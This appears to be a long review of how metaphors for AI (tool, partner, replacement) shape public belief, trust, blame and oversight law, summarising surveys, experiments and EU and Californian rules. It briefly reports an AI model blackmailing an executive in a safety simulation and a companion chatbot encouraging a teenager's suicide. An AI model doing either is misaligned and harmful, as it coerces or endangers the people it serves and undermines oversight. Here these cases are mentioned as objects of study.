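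Stone's main claim is that industry speakers consistently used the race frame, while advocates and academics mixed war, journey, ecosystem, building and others. He thinks this hurts the advocates, because they raise the alarm with talk of war but don't agree on an enemy or describe what victory would look like. The public then looks for an enemy that seems big enough, settles on a foreign state such as China, and ends up wanting its own companies to win the race.

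The first half of this claim, which describes the texts, may well be right, although Stone's talk gives examples rather than counts for each group. He takes industry speakers' consistency as a sign of strategy. But he found civil servants just as consistent, and he criticises them for never saying where their journey leads, so consistency may sometimes just be institutional habit. Advocates and academics also disagree about which AI harms are worst, and people with different worries would probably use different metaphors.

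The second half of Stone's argument, about what the public concludes, is a hypothesis. He didn't show the speeches to anyone and measure their responses, and people who comment online about committee hearings are an unusual sample of the public. He also bases his confidence that wording matters partly on experiments that described crime as a beast or a virus, but he doesn't account for a later failure to replicate them.

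Stone worked in Australian politics for a decade and lists the consultancy Diffusion.Au beside his Cambridge affiliations. At the end of the published talk, he offers his services to people planning campaigns on AI. This gives him a reason to believe that advocates are failing because of their language, since that is the problem he can help them with, but it doesn't make his coding wrong.

### The metaphors people choose for themselves

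*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of mental models through people's own metaphors. The researchers, from Stanford University and the company BetterUp, recruited 12,933 Americans through the online platform Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024. They surveyed about 1,000 people a month and missed four months for technical reasons, which left twelve months of data. The samples closely matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education.

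Each person answered the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" by completing the sentence "AI is like ..." and giving a reason. The researchers told them that accuracy didn't matter. They also blocked copying and pasting and removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, which left 11,790 valid metaphors.

The researchers then used a language model to convert each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering program to group similar ones. This placed about 80% of the answers in 50 clusters, which the researchers read, discussed and merged into 20 "dominant metaphors". Finally, they assigned each leftover answer to the nearest of the 20 if the match was close enough. About a tenth of all the metaphors fitted none of the 20.

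| Dominant metaphor | What people compared AI to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A calculator, an engine, a Swiss Army knife | 10% |
| Brain | An external brain, or a human brain without emotions | 10% |
| Search engine | A version of Google that picks the best answer | 9% |
| Assistant | A personal assistant or employee | 8% |
| Robot | A robot, sometimes the Terminator | 8% |
| Computer | A powerful computer or advanced software | 7% |
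| Library | An encyclopedia, a librarian | 5% |
| Future shaper | A force for change, like the smartphone | 5% |
| Genie | A genie, wizard or fortune teller | 4% |
| Mirror | A distorted mirror, an echo chamber | 4% |
| Child | A child who learns from those around it | 4% |
| Synthesiser | A painter or chef who combines ingredients | 3% |
| Teacher | A professor or coach | 3% |
| Friend | A knowledgeable friend, not always a reliable one | 2% |
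| Life form | A plant, a tree of knowledge | 2% |
| Animal | A dog in training, a tame wolf | 2% |
| Unexplored realm | The ocean, a jungle | 2% |
| God | An all-knowing being | 1% |
| Folklore figure | A fairy godmother, a ghost | 1% |
| Thief | A plagiarist, a stealer of jobs | 0.5% |

No single picture dominates. The tool, search engine, computer and library clusters together make up about 32% of the metaphors, and the assistant, teacher and friend clusters make up about 13%. This comparison of the tool and partner frames is rough because the clusters don't separate them cleanly. For example, the library cluster includes a librarian, and the person who called AI "an extension of my artistic abilities" is in the synthesiser cluster. The ranking also depends on how finely the researchers divided the answers. If they had counted computers and search engines as tools, tools would have made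 up more than a quarter of the total and had a clear lead over brains.

Replacement hardly appears, except among the 57 people who compared AI to a thief, and many of them were thinking of plagiarism. The survey question was about how AI works, so the answers don't show that few Americans feared for their jobs. Someone could compare AI to a calculator and still expect it to put accountants out of work.

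### Warmer and more human

Cheng and colleagues also measured how human-like each metaphor made AI seem. Their method hides the word for AI in a sentence such as "AI is a teacher" and has a language model estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

score = log [(probability of "he" + probability of "she") ÷ probability of "it"]

A metaphor counts as human-like if its score is above zero. The teacher metaphor qualifies because "He is a teacher" is a likelier sentence than "It is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the survey period. People became more likely to describe AI as a teacher, a friend, an assistant, a child, a robot or a god, and less likely to describe it as a computer, a search engine, a mirror or a synthesiser.

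To score warmth and competence, the researchers measured how close each metaphor's meaning was to 6,180 words that earlier work had tied to high or low levels of each quality. Average warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Every dominant metaphor except the thief was warm on average, including the genie and the robot, which might sound sinister. People who mentioned a genie were mostly thinking of its impressive abilities.

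The scoring makes odd mistakes with individual answers, such as rating "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Averaging over thousands of answers will even out random errors, but not any consistent bias. The trends are also based on only twelve monthly averages. The correlation with time was 0.62 for warmth (95% confidence interval about 0.07 to 0.88) and, less uncertainly, 0.80 for human-likeness (about 0.42 to 0.94).

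People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warmer and more competent trusted it more and were more willing to use it. Those who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it much less. Demographics, the date and how often people used AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3 percentage points, and adding human-likeness, warmth and competence explained another 6. For willingness to adopt AI, the figures were 10%, 2 points and 5 points. How often people used AI was the strongest single predictor of both trust and willingness to adopt it.

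These correlations can't show that a warm metaphor makes anyone trust AI. People may describe a chatbot warmly because they already trust it, perhaps because it has been useful. A generally optimistic person may do both. Everyone supplied a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so someone who had just compared AI to a wise friend might have felt some pressure to be consistent. Because each month's sample contained different people, the survey can't show whether any individual changed their mind after using a new product or reading about one. Cheng and colleagues say that their data don't support causal conclusions.

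Differences between groups are another reason to be cautious about concluding that seeing AI as human-like is enough alone to produce trust. Women and non-binary people used more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less. Non-white and older participants also used more human-like metaphors, but they trusted AI more.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that thinking of AI as a "tool" may be more accurate than thinking of it as a "genie" or a "god", and they urge designers and leaders to be careful with figurative language. The advice may be sound, but it assumes that changing the language would change how much people trust AI. Their survey did not test this, because it compared people who already pictured AI differently and did not try to change anyone's picture.

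### Since August 2024

The survey ended a year and a half before OpenAI began to advertise AI coworkers on Frontier, so its percentages may be out of date. Evidence from later years is thinner. Making Science Public compared lists of AI metaphors from August 2024 and 2025 and found a move from assistants, oracles and cognitive extensions to funhouse mirrors, Ouija boards and "theft-tech". The comparison is informal, because the blog's author drew up both lists with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and calls the boundaries between them very fuzzy.

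A bigger problem is that the first list came from metaphors in public circulation, many from marketing, while the second came mainly from academic papers. Scholars who write about metaphors for AI tend to be critical of it, so the lists could differ this much even if public opinion hadn't moved. The difference between them also runs opposite to Cheng and colleagues' finding that ordinary Americans were describing AI more warmly. Both could be true, since the two groups of people barely overlap.

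In a small study from July 2026, *Uncovering Students' Mental Models of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ganguly, Garika and Johri asked undergraduates for concept maps rather than metaphors. The students drew diagrams linking ideas with lines to show how they understood the use of generative AI. From 64 maps, the researchers identified five types of mental model: one centred on the technical process, one centred on AI as an educational tool, one that showed awareness of consequences, a "transition" model and an "integrated" model. Most students could name AI products and their uses, but their maps contained little about how the systems work or when to avoid them.

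All 64 students were taking a course on technology ethics, which probably made them more alert to consequences than other students, and the study can't show how common each type is elsewhere. It also suggests a weakness in any survey in which people choose between tool, partner and replacement. A student who knows what ChatGPT is for, but has never thought about how it works or when not to use it, may tick "tool" because the word is familiar.

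## What each picture implies about who should oversee AI

Each picture of AI carries assumptions about who is acting, what can go wrong and who should prevent it. Those assumptions favour some kinds of oversight over others, even if the person who holds the picture has never thought about regulating AI. Readers may not actually make these assumptions, however.

### One mistake, three explanations

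Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to handle overdue accounts. The agent reads billing records, sends reminders and can switch off a home's electricity remotely. One Friday it credits a payment to the wrong account and cuts off a customer who has paid her bill.

The company had allowed the agent to disconnect homes without asking anyone. An employee could have cancelled the disconnection from a screen, but it was one of 300 that day. Eleven clerks used to do this work, and the company now has two.

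| | Tool | Partner | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The company, using software | The agent and the employee together | The agent, in the clerks' old job |
| Source of the harm | Careless use or a defective product | Poor judgement that nobody checked | Giving a machine a decision that needs a person |
| Who is at fault | The company or the software's maker | The employee, or whoever arranged the supervision | The managers who handed over the job |
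| Natural remedy | Training for users, a safety standard, compensation | Closer supervision, standards of conduct, limits on the agent's authority | A rule that a person must decide, or a ban on automatic disconnection |
| What the frame hides | No person chose this customer | The agent can't owe a duty or suffer a penalty | Clerks made mistakes too, and people still run the system |

All three explanations fit the facts, but each would lead an investigator to check something different. An investigator who sees the agent as a tool would ask the software's maker for test results. One who sees it as a partner would look at the employee's workload, and one who sees it as a replacement would ask why the company got rid of nine clerks.

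### How each frame can support or weaken oversight

Hammers and toasters are both tools, but people tend to blame themselves when they hit a thumb with a hammer and the manufacturer when a toaster catches fire. A legislator who compares an AI agent to a toaster will want its maker to meet a safety standard before selling it, while one who compares it to a hammer may think that a careful user is enough. The maker has an obvious reason to prefer the hammer comparison, since it puts the responsibility on the user.

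Careful use is hard when the user is hardly involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the person responsible for an AI agent as "liable for the agent's acts, but absent when it acts". It argues that one person already can't supervise even a single agent working at machine speed, and that agents can create further agents. The power company's employee, with 300 disconnections to check in an eight-hour day, has 96 seconds for each, and training won't add to that time.

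The partner frame makes supervision seem natural. A manager wouldn't let a new clerk disconnect 300 homes in the first week. She would limit the clerk's authority, check a sample of the work and relax the limits if the work was good. She could treat an AI agent the same way. The law of agency already has rules for people who act on behalf of others. However, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that the shared word "agent" is misleading. In computer science an agent is an instrument that increases what someone can do, while in law an agent extends the legal personality of the principal, the person it acts for.

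*Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law to analyse the problems AI agents raise, but notes an apparent consensus that software can't legally be anyone's agent. It also quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks the analogy fails where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. A principal isn't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so taking the analogy literally might let the power company argue that it had authorised the agent to disconnect only people who hadn't paid.

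An AI agent that exceeds its authority can't lose its job or be sued as a human clerk could, because in law it is property and has no duties of its own. *Operational Agency* (2026) observes that tort law is designed for either a tool with little autonomy, which someone controls, or a highly autonomous person. The partner frame describes something in between, for which the law has no ready category.

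Thinking of the agent as a colleague could also lead the employee to trust it too much and approve its list without reading it. The company could then point to her approval as proof that a human was in charge. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that human involvement shouldn't "serve as a means to deflect accountability" and is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes by itself.

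Unlike the other two frames, the replacement frame raises the question of whether a machine should do this job at all. A legislator might require a human decision before every disconnection, even if the agent made fewer mistakes than the clerks, because a customer can explain to a person that she depends on an electric medical device. But anyone who thinks replacement is inevitable may see no point in such a rule. The frame can also lead legislators to focus on the wrong victims. If they think mainly about lost jobs, they may fund retraining for the nine clerks and do nothing for customers.

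### Where metaphors enter policymaking

The review by Maas, of the Institute for Law & AI, sorts its 55 analogies by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or its side effects. "Tool" describes how people relate to AI, while "companion" and "labour substitute" describe uses, so the three don't strictly compete. Billing software, for example, can be a tool in how a company relates to it and a labour substitute in what the company uses it for.

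Each analogy draws attention to different policy issues. Maas links "tool" to reliability and engineering, "companion" to privacy, deception and excessive trust, and "labour substitute" to retraining, compensation and economic disruption. He lists "usurper of human decision-making authority" separately, to cover the gradual surrender of human choice. People who fear replacement could be worried about losing their jobs or about surrendering their choices to AI, and retraining addresses only the first.

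Maas also identifies five stages at which a metaphor can affect policy:

1. Invention. In the early 1950s, Soviet ideologues attacked the comparison between people and machines. The dominant view in Soviet science came to be that computers were only "tools to think with", which Maas says held back AI research there.
2. Research. Comparing software code to legal text encouraged legal scholars to study what code does in society.
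3. Setting the agenda. Campaigners who stressed gruesome injuries helped to win bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, but had less success with "killer robots".
4. Making policy. The US military thought of the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, and this supported the creation of US Cyber Command.
5. Legislation and court cases. In the United States, a chatbot that judges compare to a search engine might share some of the legal protection that websites have for other people's content. One that they regard as creating its own content probably wouldn't.

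These cases show that metaphors and policies often go together, but they are weaker evidence that the metaphors caused the policies. Soviet ideologues condemned cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", which could have held back research whatever people called computers. Cyber Command might exist under another name if the military had never spoken of "cyberspace". Maas also cites the experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus, but its results have proved hard to reproduce.

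### The language of two laws

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) states that AI "should serve as a tool for people". This wording appears in its recitals, which explain the law's aims but aren't binding rules. Under Recital 27, "human agency and oversight" means that AI is a tool that serves people and that humans can appropriately control. The Act also fits its rules for high-risk systems into the EU's existing product-safety framework.

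Other recitals describe AI systems as less like tools, with "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and a capacity for "learning, reasoning or modelling". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* calls for built-in limits that "cannot be overridden by the system itself", a precaution that a simple tool such as a hammer doesn't need.

The binding duty is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them during use. An overseer must be able to:

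- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it;
- stop the system safely, for example with a "stop" button.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

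Article 14 draws on more than one frame. A stop button suits a machine, while automation bias is a problem of misplaced trust, which is easier to see if one thinks of the system as a partner. The Act addresses replacement mostly elsewhere, in its bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, and in the rights it preserves under data protection law over decisions made solely by machines. If the power company's agent counted as high-risk, a cancel button would meet part of the duty, but the company would still have to explain how one employee could properly monitor 300 disconnections a day.

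California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the resulting law, published by Public.Law as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still present other defences, including evidence about what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that the bill might exclude such evidence.

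The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for legislators, acknowledges that no defendant had ever succeeded with the defence that the bill rules out. Its example of an attempt is from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812 in damages and fees.

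The briefing describes AI as "tools" and says people remain responsible for the harm AI causes. It also quotes the bill's author, Maggy Krell, who wrote that AI "is replacing human intelligence in certain tasks". Krell used the replacement frame to argue for a rule that the tool frame would also support. The partner frame could support it too, since employers are often responsible for what their employees do.

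The EU duty covers design and supervision before anything goes wrong, while the Californian rule applies once someone sues. In California, the power company couldn't escape liability by blaming the agent's autonomy, but it could argue that the software's maker shared the fault. The customer might get compensation, but only after spending the weekend without electricity.

These readings rest on selected phrases, so a systematic comparison would be more reliable. In *Human like or a tool?*, Reed (2025) proposes comparing the EU Act with the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020, but describes this as research in progress.

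### Do metaphors mislead lawmakers?

Some critics think that such language leads lawmakers to regulate the wrong things. In *Mind The Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) surveyed eleven legal and policy frameworks and objected to describing AI as if it reasoned like a person and to treating autonomy as a matter of degree. In their view, an AI agent differs from a chatbot in structure, because it has access to outside tools and works in a loop, taking an action, observing the result and choosing the next action. In this sense, a small model that can change a database has a great deal of agency, while a more powerful one that only writes text has none.

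Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine what engineers control, such as an agent's instructions and permissions and the barriers between it and other systems. This is good advice for the power company, whose worst decision was to let the agent disconnect homes without approval. But they go too far when they call an agent's purpose "strictly bound" by its instructions and tools. Permissions can limit what an agent can do, but it may still misapply an instruction to disconnect only people who haven't paid.

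Autonomy also comes in degrees in one sense that matters for oversight. The company could require human approval for every disconnection, only for those in winter, or for none. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition includes "autonomously perceiving context, planning", which suggests that it is hard to describe an agent without using words for people.

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, of the US privacy group EPIC, are more concerned about who escapes blame. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (2026), they argue that human-like language draws attention away from developers. They would replace "The chatbot changed its mind" with "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs". They also want the law to treat chatbots as products and hold their makers liable for harm. They argue that companies exaggerate what AI can do, but their case for liability doesn't depend on that claim, since a very capable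 product can still be dangerous.

Rewording has limits too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests saying that a system's output contains an answer instead of saying that the system knows it. By the same method, "the agent cut off a customer" would become "the agent's output contained a disconnection command". That is accurate, but it omits that someone at the company had connected the output to the power supply.

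The word "product" isn't neutral either. Maas points out that product-safety law may handle violations of fundamental rights badly, because they don't always look like harms to consumers. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine argues that the EU Act combines two stories about AI. The first is that biased software makes unfair decisions about matters such as jobs and credit, so the Act lists high-risk uses. The second is that models become more dangerous as they grow, so the Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

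Companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, may fit neither story. They can run on fairly small models, and companionship isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Boine mentions a 14-year-old who killed himself after a chatbot he had formed a romantic relationship with encouraged him to. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation might cover some of these products, so the gap could be narrower than she suggests. But her example shows how lawmakers thinking about products and decisions could overlook a system that people treat as a partner.

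Boine concludes that removing narratives from law is "neither possible nor desirable", and that lawmakers should choose better ones. Novelli, Floridi and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial in “Artificial Intelligence”*, also accept that law needs metaphors but criticise particular ones. They argue that "hallucination", a term from psychopathology, obscures the fact that many AI errors are foreseeable results of design choices. They also argue that "black box" makes people look for responsibility inside the model and overlook how companies developed and used it.

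A technical definition wouldn't solve the problem, because it also includes some features and leaves out others. Maas cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often compare it with human performance. Krafft and colleagues suggest that comparing AI with humans may lead policymakers to focus on future threats. The critics are right that some words mislead, but the terms they prefer need the same scrutiny.

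### Tests for a good analogy

Maas recommends asking what an analogy stresses, what it leaves out and which other comparisons would fit. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) adds that working out where a metaphor fails can itself clarify a problem. Their advice and the cases above suggest five tests:

1. Is the comparison accurate on the point that matters? Artists who sued the makers of image generators called them "collage tools" that store compressed copies of existing pictures. Critics reply that the programs store no such copies. If so, the analogy fails on a point that is central to a copyright claim.
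2. Would the missing features change the decision? The tool frame leaves out the fact that no person chose which customer to cut off. That makes little difference to whether the company should compensate her, but a great deal to how closely someone should monitor the agent.
3. Would another comparison, equally apt, lead to a different rule? A chatbot resembles both a search engine and an author. Judges who could reasonably choose either need some further reason for their decision.
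4. Does it assign responsibility to someone who could have prevented the harm? An employee with 96 seconds per case probably couldn't have, but the manager who set the agent's permissions could.
5. Will it still fit when the technology changes? US export controls in the 1990s used fixed thresholds for "high-performance computers", which treated a fast-moving technology as if it stood still. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could have the same problem.

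A frame can pass these tests for one decision and fail them for another. In the power-company case, the tool frame works well for deciding who should pay, because under it the company can't blame its software. It is less helpful for deciding how much authority to give the agent. Comparing the agent to a new clerk helps more there, since it suggests starting with low limits and checking a sample of the work. The replacement frame is the most useful of the three for deciding whether a customer should be able to speak to a person before her electricity goes off, which the other two comparisons don't settle.

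## Whether descriptions of AI change beliefs about mind, trust and blame

Calling an AI system a companion or teammate can lead people to think it has more of a mind, according to several experiments since 2020. The effects on trust are less consistent, and the effects on blame depend on which parties people could blame. Most of these experiments compare descriptions similar to the tool and partner frames, so they provide little evidence about the replacement frame.

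### An early test with a travel chatbot

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues asked Americans to plan a trip with a chatbot. They told different groups that it was modelled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, and gave a control group no description. A trained worker actually typed the chatbot's replies without knowing which description each participant had read, so any difference in the ratings should come from the description.

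Before the conversation, people who expected the executive or the professional predicted that the chatbot would be easier to use, rating it 3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.4 from those who expected the toddler or the teenager. Afterwards the order reversed, with the first group rating it 3.6 and the second 4.0, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The second group was also keener to go on using the chatbot. Khadpe and colleagues think users judge a system by the gap between what they expected and what they got. In a later experiment, however, people who hadn't yet used the chatbot were more interested in trying the versions that sounded competent and warm, so a description that attracts users may also leave them disappointed.

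The main experiment was small, with 140 people, and didn't include a description of a tool. All four descriptions were of human characters but still produced quite different reactions, so "partner" probably covers several frames with different effects.

### Companions, tools and machines

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, compared the tool and partner frames. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos about language models, or no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how the models learn from data. In the one section that differed, the machine video explained how a model generates text, the tool video explained which tasks a model suits, and the companion video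 presented the model as a potential social partner with intentions of its own.

Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired. The average rating was 2.76 among people who saw the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. Judging by the reported confidence intervals, the difference is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.11 for political metaphors.

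The companion video raised ratings of language models' cognitive capacities from 4.47 to 5.00 and of their emotional capacities from 1.62 to 2.15, but had no effect on ratings of physiological ones. A rating of 2.15 is still near the bottom of the scale, so viewers mostly denied that language models have emotions. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers seem to have drawn some conclusions of their own. The tool and machine videos didn't reduce how much of a mind people saw in language models.

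Trust followed a different pattern. People who saw the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who saw the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31 out of 7). In the survey by Cheng and colleagues, Americans who chose warmer metaphors for AI trusted it more, but a warm description from someone else evidently doesn't always increase trust.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and again found that the companion video increased belief in mental capacities. This time, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of an invented language model called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen, and the differences between groups were no larger than chance would produce.

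The one exception was that people who had seen the machine video accepted 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups. Describing AI as a machine could therefore help users notice errors, but participants had nothing at stake in the quiz, so the result may not apply to a patient deciding whether to follow medical advice.

The companion frame combines at least two ideas, that AI acts on its own and that it has feelings. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) tested these separately in four experiments with 2,702 people, describing an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling the AI sentient did more than calling it autonomous to make people see a mind in it and to increase their moral concern for AI in general, while calling it autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening. Each description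 also made people more likely to assume the other quality, particularly when the AI was described as sentient. A "coworker" that completes tasks alone and a "companion" that offers sympathy could therefore cause different worries, even though both are described as partners.

### Teammates and trustworthy machines

The word "teammate" had a similar effect in an experiment where 485 American students imagined either an AI or a person joining their team at work. Students who imagined an AI rated its agency (its ability to plan and act on reasons) at 4.68 out of 7 when the text called it a "teammate" and at 4.35 when the text called it "support". The difference, about 0.27 standard deviations, fell just short of statistical significance. The label made no difference when the newcomer was a person, perhaps because the students already assumed that people can plan.

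A stronger contrast, between an AI "teammate" and an AI "tool", produced a clearer result among 505 other students, who saw more agency and more conscious experience in the teammate. Students who saw more agency were also more willing to work with the AI. By one statistical estimate, the "teammate" label raised willingness by 0.13 points through this belief about agency but lowered it by 0.35 points in some other way. Fear for one's job may explain the reduction, although nobody measured it. The split between the two effects is also uncertain, because the experiment randomly assigned the label but not the belief about agency.

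In a survey of 751 Americans who use AI at work at least once a week, those who already saw it as a teammate tended to rate it more favourably. They may have come to see it that way because it had been useful. If so, a manager can't expect the same goodwill from announcing that a new program is a teammate.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports findings from Germany that descriptions stressing AI's machine-like qualities can increase trust. In the first experiment, 862 adults read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article stressed either progress or risk. It also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way.

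In the article about risk, machine-like wording raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.36 standard deviations. Human-like wording raised it by 0.28 points, but that result wasn't statistically significant after correction for testing several outcomes. In the article about progress, the estimated effect of machine-like wording on trust was zero. The precision of machine-like wording may reassure readers who have just learned about the dangers, while readers of good news need less reassurance.

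In the second experiment, 868 adults read an article about AI and labour shortages, then chatted with one of two chatbots. "Kai" had a human picture and a warm manner, while "InfoBot" had a picture of a chip and a factual manner. People who chatted with Kai felt more personally connected to it, by about half a standard deviation, but did not trust it more. Their estimated trust was 0.15 points lower than that of people who chatted with InfoBot (confidence interval −0.37 to 0.07). Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that people can feel connected to a chatbot and still be cautious about whether it is useful or safe.

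### Who gets the credit and who gets the blame

In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold the portrait *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500 and announced that it "was created by an artificial intelligence". The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the image, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer whose published code Obvious had apparently reused.

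The sale prompted *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether such language affects who gets the credit. About 320 people read a story about a similar artwork. The story described the AI either as a human artist's tool or as an artist itself. In some versions the work sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

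When the AI was described as an artist, participants gave it about 0.3 standard deviations more responsibility. They gave the human artist about 0.4 less and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm about 0.35 more. The shifts away from the human artist and towards the technologist were even larger when participants divided $400,000 in prize money or fines. The pattern was much the same for praise and blame.

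This gives some support to the ethicists who argued that calling a radiology program an "assistant" lets responsibility shift away from the radiologist. But in the art experiment, participants shifted much of the responsibility to another human. If people reacted the same way to the X-ray program, calling it a colleague might lead them to blame the radiologist less and the developer more.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports a later experiment that included questions about the company behind an AI. It builds on research into how grammar affects blame. In one earlier experiment, readers blamed a woman more for a fire when the text said "she toppled the candle" than when it said "the candle toppled". In the new study, 122 students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical program from a company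 called Health A.I. The program recommended a dangerous cold remedy, and several people went to hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error". In the instrument version, the program generated the recommendation, and the company had a larger part in the story.

Students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100. The AI's average rating was 50 in the agent version and 49 in the instrument version. With so few students, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −12 to 13 points, so the wording could have had a sizeable effect in either direction. It did seem to affect students with little experience of AI, who blamed the AI more in the agent version, while experienced students did not.

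Two robot studies by Kopp and colleagues also suggest that experience matters. Factory workers saw a robot as more human when the text called it "Paul" and said it waited patiently during their lunch break, but technology students didn't. However, the studies used different methods, so experience may not explain the difference.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* concludes that agentive wording is dangerous because it leads even experienced people to hold AI companies less responsible. The averages do not support this. If anything, the company's average score for responsibility was slightly higher when the AI was described as an agent (72) than when it was described as an instrument (69). The conclusion relies on a model in which the effect of wording varies with experience. The "main effect" reported from such a model applies to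 people with one particular level of experience, and it can differ from the average effect or even have the opposite sign. The result is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it is not yet a reason to think that agentive wording reduces the blame companies receive.

### Human-like verbs and an explicit warning

The most thorough test of anthropomorphic language found almost no effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans with no background in computer science and randomly gave each person one of five reading packets. Each packet contained seven or eight pages from three published articles. The analysis included the 815 of 900 people who passed a reading test.

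Two of the packets were about language models and two were about recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. For each technology, one packet described it in human-like terms and the other gave the same substance in plain terms. The human-like packet on language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain one referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

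The fifth packet, which the researchers named Doomsday, was an explicit warning. Its three articles were the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak about the dangers of AI, and Anthropic's report of a simulation in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

Participants answered questions on five subjects before and after reading:

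- Responsibility: they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by how responsible each was for harm in short scenarios.
- Loss of control: they agreed or disagreed with statements such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI.
- Replacement: they said whether AI would match doctors and teachers, whether they would prefer it to them, and whether it would replace experts and human company.
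- Safety testing: they rated how far testing can prevent harm, errors and misuse.
- Society: they said whether AI's overall effect is positive or negative.

An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't provide evidence that there is none. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is some effect

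A value of 8 means that the data are eight times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. The Bayes factor for an effect is the inverse of this ratio. The researchers counted anything above 3 as moderate evidence and anything above 10 as strong. The table shows their results, with the two technologies combined in the middle column.

| Subject | Evidence that human-like wording had no effect | Evidence that answers changed after the warning |
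|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| Responsibility of the AI | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Loss of control | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| Replacement, all six questions | 9.2 | 0.1 |
| Safety testing | 8.0 | 37 |
| Effect on society | 8.2 | 147,324 |

Human-like wording had no clear effect on any subject. The results also favoured no effect for five of the six separate questions about replacement, and were inconclusive for the sixth, about whether AI would match teachers.

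These numbers depend on how large an effect the researchers thought plausible. On the five-point scales, they assumed a typical effect would be about half a point. When they assumed effects half that size and analysed the technologies separately, only two of 13 outcomes for language models and three of 13 for recommendation systems still showed moderate evidence of no effect. The experiment makes large effects of wording unlikely, but it could easily have missed a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

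With language models, for example, agreement with the statements about losing control fell by 0.29 points after the human-like packet and by 0.41 after the plain one. The reported significance test implies a confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.03 to 0.27. Human-like verbs may have left readers a little more worried about control than the plain packet did, or may have made no difference.
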